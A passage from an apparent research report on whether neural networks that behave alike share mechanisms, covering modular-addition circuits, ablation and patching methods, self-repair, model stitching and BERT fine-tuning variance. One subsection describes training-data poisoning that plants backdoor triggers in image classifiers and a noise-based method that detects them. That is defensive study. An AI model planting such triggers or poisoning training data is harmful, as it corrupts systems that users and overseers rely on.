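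Many networks were neither a clear Clock nor a clear Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero to its normal level, networks tended to switch from Pizza to Clock as the strength rose, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. The rest also solved the task, but Zhong and colleagues did not explain how most of them did so.

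### One algorithm or two

Two replies in 2025 argued that the networks have more in common than this. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose that the networks all use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

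The number 59 is prime, so it does not split into smaller divisors in this way. But neurons that share a circle respond to candidate answers that lie close together on that circle. Candidates close together on one circle are usually far apart on another, so across a few circles only the right answer is favored on all of them. McCracken and colleagues supported this account by replacing neurons with simple sine waves fitted to their activity. The networks mostly stayed accurate across a wide range of designs and training settings.

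This proposal is consistent with the earlier findings. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can be very different, and compare them to two programs that run the same search with different data structures. They use the word "algorithm" only for the whole network's strategy.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the circuits themselves are equivalent. They model a neuron's input as

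cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the neuron's phases for the two numbers. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the activity of a group of neurons fills a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the activity forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. The Clock's single circle cannot arise at this stage in either case. When they examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the activity in a group of neurons, and the points formed the Pizza's disc. This is their most direct evidence, because it comes from a network that the other side had classified as a Clock.

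Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Two designs were transformers, one with constant attention and one with trainable attention, like Models A and B. The other two were simpler networks that either add the embeddings or place them side by side. The researchers measured the distance between designs on several properties, with zero meaning no difference. The scale differs slightly between properties, so the distance between the two simple designs serves as a reference.

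| Property | Constant vs. trainable attention | Adding vs. side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to which neurons respond most | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.78 | 1.35 |

The two transformers are almost the same in where their neurons respond most, but their difference in gradient symmetricity is more than half the difference between the two simple designs. All three differences between the transformers are statistically significant.

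Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated gradient symmetricity over all 59³ combinations of inputs and answers, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. Neither of the two measures always separated networks with constant attention from those with trainable attention. This counts less against the measures than it seems to, because they are meant to identify algorithms rather than types of attention, and Zhong and colleagues had already found networks between the two extremes. A network with trainable attention that scores like a Pizza may be using the Pizza algorithm.

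The most likely explanation is that networks with trainable attention mostly follow the Pizza's geometry but also do some multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves report that a few neurons in these networks respond directly to a + b, and they describe attention as a weak source of nonlinearity. Yet even a small amount of multiplication could matter a lot under perturbation. However their algorithms are classified, Model A lost most of its accuracy at some values of a − b when only one circle was left, and Model B did not.

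The number of mechanisms therefore depends on how finely they are defined. If a mechanism is just the strategy of combining several circles, there is only one. If the definition includes whether the network multiplies, there are at least two. If it includes how much the network multiplies, the mechanisms form a continuous range, like the range between escape and release in the crab circuits. A perturbation can measure where a network lies on that range, but researchers still have to decide where to divide it into separate mechanisms.

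### Two networks that draw the same skull

Researchers can also check a compositional pattern-producing network on every input. The network takes a pixel's position and outputs its color, so running it on every pixel draws an image. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) points out that this image shows the network's behavior on all its inputs at once. The activity of each internal neuron also forms an image.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw seemingly identical skulls. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing their favorites from 15 variations. For the second, the researchers gave a network of the same shape random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting all the weights in small steps that reduce the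 error.

In the evolved network's internal images, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted, and some neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. The trained network's internal images were an irregular patchwork, and its activity became symmetric only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organization a *unified factored representation*, because it stores each regularity once and keeps different features separate. They call the second a *fractured entangled representation*.

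To test what this difference means, they took one weight at a time, varied it over a range and redrew the image at each step. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the image and nearly always broke its symmetry.

A simpler case shows how a weight can reveal what the output does not. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function y = |x|. Suppose one network calculates |x| and multiplies it by a single weight, and another has a separate weight for each side:

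y = k(σ(x) + σ(−x))

y = k₁σ(x) + k₂σ(−x)

If all three weights are 1, both networks output |x| for every x. Raising k to 1.2 in the first network makes both sides of its graph steeper, while raising k₁ to 1.2 in the second makes only the right side steeper. At x = −2, the first network now outputs 2.4 and the second still outputs 2.

But the first network also has weights inside each σ, and changing one of those would break the symmetry too, so a single sweep that breaks the symmetry is weak evidence of which network it came from. A sweep that changes both sides together is stronger evidence, and the strongest is how common such sweeps are among all the weights. Kumar and colleagues chose the sweeps they display to show both networks at their best while staying representative, and they published the full set so readers can check. They report that all the weights in the trained skull network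 gave similarly meaningless distortions.

Another objection is that the trained network might look orderly if we examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones. Kumar and colleagues tested this by plotting the main directions of internal activity and by changing many weights at once in random directions. Again, only the evolved skull varied in meaningful ways, so the disorder is unlikely to come just from looking at neurons one at a time.

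The comparison has more serious limits. It covers only three images in detail (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), all successes from a website where most random networks draw shapeless blobs. Readers have to judge much of the evidence by eye. The networks also agree only within the frame of the picture. Lehman and Stanley note that the function |x| matches a repeating triangle wave between −1 and 1, so two networks could match there and differ completely outside.

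Picbreeder's users chose among small variations of an image, generation after generation, so networks that produced appealing variations when changed had an advantage. The sweeps test for nearly the same property, and it is therefore unsurprising that the evolved networks do well. Their success does not show that people would find similar organization in networks from other sources.

The comparison also does not isolate gradient descent as the cause of the disorder, because the evolved networks started small and grew, acquired symmetry long before they drew a skull, and had no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as its target, produced much larger networks than the originals. This suggests that pursuing a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues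 do not claim that every network trained by gradient descent must be fractured.

These limits don't affect the basic finding that networks with the same output can respond very differently to a change in one weight. Mathematical work on weight noise had already shown that this was possible. In the skull example, the networks' responses differ in form as well as size.

### Reading the network directly

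In an artificial network, unlike in a crab, a researcher can look up every weight and every neuron's activity and use them to calculate the effect of any perturbation. Perturbing the network therefore adds no information beyond what its weights already contain. This might suggest that perturbation is unnecessary and that researchers should just inspect the network directly.

The trouble is that a list of weights is not yet an explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations a network allows when it is small enough to search thoroughly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, for example

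(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit in the network and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

A single neuron can have two readings. Suppose its activity is a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. If activity above 0.5 counts as "true", the neuron computes OR. If the cutoff is 1.5, it computes AND. Both readings fit all four inputs, and the weights do not determine which cutoff is correct.

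The second approach starts from a possible algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and used activation patching to test whether groups of neurons played the role of each algorithm's intermediate steps. They checked whether patching changed the network's output as it would in the algorithm. They found that 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

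The problem grew with the size of the network. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four operations.

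A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones gave a similar result. Its last layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The whole network has at least 3,209 if the rest of it contains at least one.

These results count against the claim that one can simply read off a network's mechanism, but they are also a problem for perturbation, because thousands of explanations passed tests that already relied on it. Running a circuit alone is a drastic ablation, and the search for algorithms used activation patching.

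But the counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A network with redundant or degenerate pathways contains more than one working circuit, so more than one of the 85 circuits they found may be correct. Many of the readings also differ only in the role of one or two neurons.

Stricter tests might rule out some of the remaining explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out. They also point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It matters more for judging whether two networks work in the same way, because each could have many explanations and the comparison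 could depend on which ones the researcher chose.

### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Sun and Toneva try to avoid this difficulty by asking whether two networks share a mechanism without specifying the mechanism. They define two mechanistic interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The answer still depends on the chosen level of description.

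The test relies on samples because nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation. Researchers make variants of each of the two networks by changing components that play no part in the behavior, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then check whether a network's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other network. Two sets of activity count as close if a linear transformation can turn each into the other, so rotating or stretching the activity makes no difference.

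In each of n rounds, the test makes this comparison once from each network's side. If s is the number of times that a network's own variant is at least as close as the other network, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the mechanisms are the same, the network's own variant should win about half of the comparisons, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If the mechanisms are different enough for the variant to win every time, s/n is 2 and the score is zero. If the variant wins 150 of the 200 comparisons in 100 rounds, the score is 0.5.

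By this formula, the average score of 0.43 among the hard-coded sorting programs means a network's own variant won roughly 79% of the comparisons. The score of 0.01 between sorting and counting programs means it won more than 99%. The test therefore detected differences even among the sorting programs.

The test is harder to apply to trained language models. To make variants of GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva changed components outside the circuits that earlier studies had identified. But if several circuits can produce the same behavior, as in the XOR networks, a component outside one circuit may belong to another. Changing that component could then alter part of the mechanism, and the score would depend on which circuit the earlier researchers had found.

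Sun and Toneva also used the test to compare two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next word or punctuation mark and naming a word's part of speech. The score averaged 0.48 and was significantly higher when the next item was a closing bracket, a closing quotation mark or sentence-ending punctuation. They had expected this, because predicting such items depends mainly on grammar. The score for articles and prepositions was no different from the average. These results fit the idea that the score reflects shared mechanisms, but nobody knows in enough detail how GPT-2 performs either task to check this.

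## Removing and exchanging parts of trained networks

Nobody can list every possible circuit in a language model. To learn what a part does, researchers usually remove it or replace its activity and see how the output changes. The result depends on what they put in its place.

### What to put in place of a missing part

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) uses four methods to replace a neuron's activity. Zero ablation sets the activity to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a separate set of prompts. Resampling inserts the activity from a different prompt. Activation patching does the same, but the experimenter picks the prompt, such as a related question with a different answer, to test a hypothesis.

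Suppose a part has activity h(x) on the input x and adds βh(x) to the score of an answer. The replacements change the score by these amounts, where h̄ is the part's average activity and x′ is the other input:

| Replacement | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Zero | −βh(x) |
| Mean | β(h̄ − h(x)) |
| Resampling or patching | β(h(x′) − h(x)) |

Zero ablation measures how large a neuron's activity is, while methods that substitute activity from other inputs, such as mean ablation, measure how much it differs from that activity. If the score rises by β per unit of activity, and a neuron's activity is 5.1 on one question and 5 on average, zero ablation lowers the score by 5.1β and mean ablation lowers it by 0.1β.

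Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that, in a network that adds up the contributions of its parts, the effect of patching a part doesn't limit the effect of ablating it, or vice versa. For example, suppose a network answers "yes" if the sum of two activities is positive. On one question both activities are −0.5, and on another both are 2. Patching either activity from the second question into the first makes the sum 1.5 and changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Ablating either activity by setting it to zero changes neither answer, so each part looks dispensable even though patching it changes the answer.

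Zero ablation can also give different results for networks that differ only trivially. Suppose a ReLU neuron is positive on every input, has an average activity of 2, and the network outputs its activity unchanged. Adding 5 to the neuron's bias and subtracting 5 in the next layer leaves the output the same. But setting the neuron to zero makes the output 0 in the original network and −5 in the altered one. Replacing the neuron's activity with its average in each network gives an output of 2 in both.

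### Networks that memorized their training data

In an early success for ablation, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used it to distinguish networks that had memorized their training data, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They trained image classifiers on data with some, all or none of the labels randomly shuffled. A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorizing them. All the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on their training images, so training accuracy could not distinguish them. Morcos and colleagues then set more and more units to zero in random order. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer units were removed, and they were also more sensitive to random noise in their activity. The researchers proposed that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so a random ablation is more likely to remove something the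 network needs.

Networks trained on different labels also give different answers, so a better comparison keeps the labels the same. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on the same correctly labelled photographs, varying only the starting weights, image order and learning rate. The five networks that did best on new images tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst. In a separate group of 192 networks with varied training settings, tolerance of ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new images, so ablation can help predict how a network will handle new data.

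But tolerance also depends on how a network was trained. Batch normalization, a common method that standardizes each unit's activity during training, made networks more tolerant. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also helped, but only up to a point. Networks that had memorized shuffled labels with dropout could lose about the same share of units as dropout had switched off before their accuracy fell quickly. A network can tolerate that much loss by making just enough copies of the memorized information. Someone who compared two networks without knowing how they were trained could mistake the effect of these copies for a sign that one network had learned a better rule.

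Later work found that the ranking depends on what is removed. *On the importance of single directions* had removed random units, but *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) also removed the combinations of units that account for most of a layer's activity. Networks that had not memorized were more robust to random ablations but the most vulnerable to these targeted ones. A network that concentrates its computation in a few directions can lose many others with little harm.

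The contrast between memorizing and generalizing may also be too simple, because memorization can build on the mechanism that generalizes instead of replacing it. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied a language model that answers questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The model has to identify the mentor to work out the answer, but it could skip this step if it had memorized the answer. Ablating the mentor's identity inside the model showed that memorized answers relied on this step too.

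### Noise that reveals a backdoor

Adding noise to a network's activity disturbs all its parts without removing any of them. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add noise after every layer's activation function:

ã = φ(z) + σξ.

Here φ(z) is the activity without noise, ξ is noise drawn from a normal distribution, and σ sets the noise's strength. They run the same image through the network many times and record how often each answer appears. An image's *escape noise* is the lowest σ at which its original answer appears in at most half of the runs. Average escape noise fell steadily as the share of randomly labeled training images rose, which fits the earlier results on memorization. Adding noise to the inputs or weights produced no such consistent pattern.

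Strong noise reveals something else. Ren and colleagues prove that the activity of each layer splits into

σv + r(x),

where v depends on the noise and the weights but not on the image, and r(x) stays below a fixed limit however large σ becomes. With enough noise, the image no longer affects how often each answer appears, and the remaining pattern of answers is a property of the network.

This pattern can expose a backdoor, which an attacker creates by adding a few poisoned examples to the training data. A backdoored network behaves normally on ordinary images but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a trigger. Under strong noise, normal networks gave a wide range of answers, while backdoored networks nearly always gave the attacker's answer. This held for five kinds of attack and three network architectures. Adding simple noise to the inputs did not have the same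 effect. So a perturbation can distinguish networks that behave the same on ordinary images, even if the examiner does not know the trigger.

The signal was weaker in vision transformers, where the answers spread out again as the noise increased, and in networks with fewer layers. The noise also has the same strength for every neuron, so rescaling a neuron would change its sensitivity without changing the network's function. Morcos and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling the noise to each neuron's usual variation.

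### When other parts compensate

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant if the rest of the network compensates for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, tested on factual prompts such as ones about which sport a player plays. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer and by how much that score changed when they replaced the layer's activity with its activity on other prompts.

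For most layers and prompts, the second number was smaller than the first, although it should be at least as large because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information. When the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18 on one prompt, for example, the attention part of layer 20 began to contribute more. Later layers that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less. Suppose one layer adds 3 to the score and a later layer subtracts 1. If ablating the first layer makes the later layer subtract only 0.5 and a third layer add 1.5 more, the score falls by 1 instead of 3.

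This model was trained without dropout, which might otherwise have explained the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) later found the same effect in individual attention heads across several model families and sizes, mostly in later layers. The repair was imperfect, so ablating a head usually still caused a small loss.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that researchers have traced some of this repair to layer normalization rather than a backup circuit. Layer normalization rescales a model's internal activity to a standard size. Removing one contribution makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges the others. Khemais shows that a mismatch between patching and ablation, which can look like repair, can arise without any compensation, as in the example with two activities.

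One can look for a real backup by ablating parts in combination. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures the effect of removing a part u twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main parts S. The score is the increase,

(effect of removing u without S) − (effect of removing u with S present).

For example, Model D from the start of this report keeps two copies of the cue *a* and outputs the larger. When *a* is 1, removing the second copy changes nothing if the first is present but lowers the output from 1 to 0 if the first is gone, so the second copy scores 1. Removing an irrelevant part has no effect in either case, so that part scores 0.

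The songbirds' brains needed days to adjust to losing an area, but a language model compensates within a single run, so an experimenter never sees in its output the effect of the loss without compensation. If two models respond differently to losing a similar part, the part may still do the same job in both, with a stronger backup in one.

### Neurons that pass one test and fail another

Yavuz found a case where two ablations gave opposite results for the same neurons. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Yavuz picked the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most and set them to zero. This reduced the model's margin, the difference in score between the right and the wrong city, by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for reworded and new questions.

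But replacing the neurons' activity with their activity on other questions about capitals left the margin almost unchanged. Their activity hardly varies between questions. Its typical size was 2.53, and it typically differed from the neuron's average by only 0.12. The model's good answers therefore depend on this nearly constant signal, but the signal seems to contain no information about the particular question. An experimenter who used only zero ablation could easily have concluded that these neurons store capitals.

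In the image classifiers, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average did more harm than setting them to zero, possibly because many ReLU neurons are often at zero, which makes it a more normal value for them than the average. With either replacement, a difference between two networks may reflect how unusual the replacement value is for each of them.

Yavuz also changed the activity of 12 neurons in a model and tested how many of them the effect required. Three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The right answer is Scar, but the model first has to identify the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the models prefer the intermediate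 answer (Simba in this example) in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tried all of them. Usually a few neurons were enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was unsure, as measured by a small margin, and in 4 of the 13 with a large margin. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the data. Two models could therefore seem to differ in redundancy when they really differ in confidence.

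Patching in activity from an unrelated question also removed most of the margin, typically 85% to 92%, so even the patching result is not specific to the intermediate answer. Some of the effect probably comes from disrupting the right answer rather than inserting the name Simba.

### A chip with no Donkey Kong transistor

Finding the parts that a behavior depends on does not show what those parts do, even in a machine that people designed and fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated a microprocessor running video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped every game. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong or Space Invaders, but this does not show that those transistors have a function specific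 to that game.

The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and some games need an operation that others can do without. The lesions correctly showed what each game needed but gave a misleading picture of how the chip works. A comparison of two networks could mislead in the same way. If removing a part breaks a behavior in one network but not in the other, the networks may still use the same algorithm and differ only in which operations share that part.

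### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Differences between circuits can also come from the search rather than the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. A model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. The rule stayed the same while the researchers varied how common the words were in the models' training data. There were five conditions, four levels of word frequency and a mixed control. The researchers searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

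The search removes one connection at a time and leaves it out if resampling its activity barely changes the output. Circuits for rare and common words came out different, but in the largest model most of the difference came from repeating the search. Two circuits for different word frequencies had on average only 37% of their combined connections in common, and two circuits for the same frequency had only 38%. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

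A transfer test checked whether the remaining differences mattered. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one condition, such as rare words. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the average gain on the others:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on other conditions) / (gain on the same condition).

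The value would be near 0 if the added connections helped only with their own kind of word, and 1 if they helped equally everywhere. In the largest model, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, so the value was 0.97. The other models had values from 0.81 to 0.96. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

The connections that appeared in all five conditions were not enough by themselves, achieving only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model. But connections that appeared in at least three conditions worked almost as well as the full circuits in every model except the smallest, where the estimate was too unstable to use. This is probably because the model has several interchangeable routes for the same information, and each search keeps a different selection of them.

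Some of the evidence is less clear. In the largest model, circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rare words, while circuits for rare words were 92% accurate on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger. Results from a second task, matching a verb to its subject, support their explanation, since the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

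They also swapped internal activity between prompts with rare and common words. In the four larger models, the answer moved with the activity at least 94% of the time, as often as in swaps between prompts with similar words. But in two of those models they made the swap in the last layer, where the activity may already contain the finished answer. If it does, the swap would work no matter how the model had found the answer.

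A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points also remained for each circuit's own condition. It disappeared under zero ablation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling probably caused it. That seems premature, because zero ablation reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to show. Under mean ablation, the advantage in two of the models was about 7 points, which is larger than under resampling but not statistically significant.

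### Could the test have found two mechanisms?

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and, after another, to ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, a separate ablation test confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads and using the table depended on the feed-forward layers.

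The same procedure separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule overlapped by 79%, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This shows that the procedure can detect a large difference between rules that use separate parts, but it might miss a difference between rules that share parts. The researchers had also excluded the one model that failed the ablation test. The copying experiment could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Its circuits consist of connections between whole components, so it also cannot rule out differences at particular word positions or in finer features within a component.

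All 75 circuits describe how one model handles different words, so they do not show that two separately trained models work in the same way. They do provide a baseline, because circuits from two models should differ by more than circuits from repeated searches of one model before anyone attributes the difference to the models. In ten training runs of Pythia-160m, He and colleagues found that between one and five attention heads were enough to carry a name. Attributing this variation to the runs would require knowing how much the number changes when the search is repeated on the model from a single run.

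The transfer test is hard to extend to two models. Researchers can add a connection from one circuit to another in the same model, but an attention head in one model has no obvious counterpart in a model trained from a different seed.

### Shared cores in different models

Schiffman avoids this problem by comparing directions of activity instead of connections. The method searches for directions along which activity varies a lot between inputs and that also strongly affect the output. Schiffman calls a small set of these directions a core if keeping only them preserves the behavior and removing them destroys it.

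Schiffman looked for cores in six language models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each model, a single direction in the later layers was enough to match a verb to its subject. Reversing the activity along it made the wrong verb form more probable than the right one. For example, after "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. The positions of prompts along this direction were also correlated between models from different families, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.94.

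This is good evidence that the models represent grammatical number similarly near the end of their computation, but weaker evidence that they determine the number in the same way. Any model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are" needs some internal signal for singular and plural, and different procedures could produce that signal.

A task with several steps gives a better test. In the task He and colleagues used, a model has to complete a sentence about John and Mary by noticing which name is repeated and answering with the other one. When Schiffman removed the core at the last word, the answer mostly stayed intact, even though flipping that core's activity could reverse it. Accuracy approached chance only after Schiffman also removed a core at the repeated name. An experimenter who had removed only the last word's core might have concluded it was unimportant.

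Schiffman then fitted a linear rule that predicts how a change at the repeated name affects the core at the last word. With activities translated between the models, one model's rule explained an average of 60% of this effect in another, compared with 77% for the second model's own rule. This is more direct evidence of a shared mechanism than the agreement direction, because the rule describes a step in the computation and not just its result.

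Ablation can also exaggerate the difference between two networks. The networks that Schiffman trained on modular addition became harder to break by removing dimensions, although they needed no more dimensions for the task. Their cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions as they added more circles to represent the numbers. For addition modulo 53, there are 26 possible circles, and one is enough in principle.

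The cause seems to be weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Suppose circles contribute equally to the right answer and their contributions must add up to 1. One circle with strength 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1, while four circles with strength 1/4 have a total penalty of 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. Spreading the contributions over more circles therefore reduces the penalty. When Schiffman turned off weight decay after the networks had learned the task, the cores stayed small.

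Two snapshots of one network could therefore give the same answers but respond very differently to ablation. Removing 20 dimensions might ruin the early snapshot's performance and leave the later one's intact. The later snapshot is more redundant, but only because it has more copies of the same method.

### Joining two networks together

Instead of removing parts, one can exchange them between networks. In *model stitching*, researchers connect the first layers of one network, f, to the last layers of another, g, through a simple trainable layer T:

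h(x) = g_last(T(f_first(x))).

To test whether two trained networks are compatible at a given layer, researchers join part of one to part of the other through a transformation T. They keep both networks fixed and train only T. If the combined network is as accurate as the original network g, they count the two as compatible at that layer. *Model Stitching* extended the method to networks whose layers have different shapes and found unexpectedly high accuracy in small image classifiers. Many researchers took compatibility as a sign that two networks capture similar information.

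Two models can be fully compatible even though they rely on different cues, as with models A and B from the start of this report. A uses the cue *a*, B uses *b*, and the cues always agree in the available data. If T passes A's value of *a* to the part of B that normally receives *b*, the combined model is always right on that data.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that parts of two trained networks can be joined and still classify accurately even when the networks rely on different features. They used pictures of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background color. One network learned to rely on the color and the other on the shape, and both had over 98% accuracy on these pictures. Connecting the first layers of the color network to the last layers of the shape network gave higher accuracy than the shape network alone, at all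 five layers they tried.

Information about shape might have leaked through the color network, so Smith and colleagues repeated the test with plain colored images that contained no digits. They connected a network that recognized these colors to one that had learned digits in shades of gray, and trained T on the colored images. The combined network classified the colors with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99% on digits. Even random noise worked in place of the first network's activity, as long as it formed ten distinct clusters. The last layers only need ten groups that T can map to the ten patterns they learned to classify.

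The experiments with plain colors and noise differ from normal stitching because they train T on a different task from the one the second network learned. But the experiment with colored digits follows the standard procedure and has the same problem. A failed stitch is not conclusive either, since training may have failed to find a good T.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents the original image. They train T on these artificial images to reproduce the second network's responses to them, then test the combined network on ordinary images.

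Suppose the first network recognizes only color. An artificial image that it treats like a red 0 might be a red blur with no digit. The second network, which recognizes shapes, does not detect a 0 in the blur, so T cannot be trained to translate "red" into "0". The stricter test found much lower similarity between networks that relied on different cues. It also showed that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors, differ more from ordinary networks than earlier stitching work suggested.

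Athanasiadis and colleagues have no independent measure of how similar two networks are, so they judge the method by whether it separates networks with known differences. The method's advantage over ordinary stitching comes from using artificial images, because two networks can respond differently to these even when they respond the same way to every ordinary image.

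## Testing models with equal scores on unusual inputs

Unusual inputs can also separate two networks that have similar scores on a standard test, without anyone joining them together or looking inside.

### One hundred versions of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

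On new MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then ran the models on HANS, a test designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. The models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on these examples, and from 0% to 66% on the simplest kind, which swaps the subject and object.

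Chance in the choice of test examples cannot explain such a wide range. If every model had the average accuracy of 28%, their scores on 1,000 independent examples would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, but the actual standard deviation was 12 points. Small gaps on ordinary tests, however, can be mostly chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT on another task, where the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited data. Only about 7% of the variance therefore came from lasting differences between the runs.

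All 100 models were right at least 93% of the time on HANS examples where the shortcut gave the correct answer, so the best models did not do better on the difficult examples just by answering "implies" less often. They must have used some information about sentence structure, while the worst models behaved almost as if word order did not matter. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) notes that dividing the models by their HANS scores gives nearly the same two groups as dividing them by the paths between their weights.

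### Why training leaves the choice open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind. The training procedure for models A and B from the start of this report is underspecified because the two cues always agree in the data and nothing in training favors one over the other.

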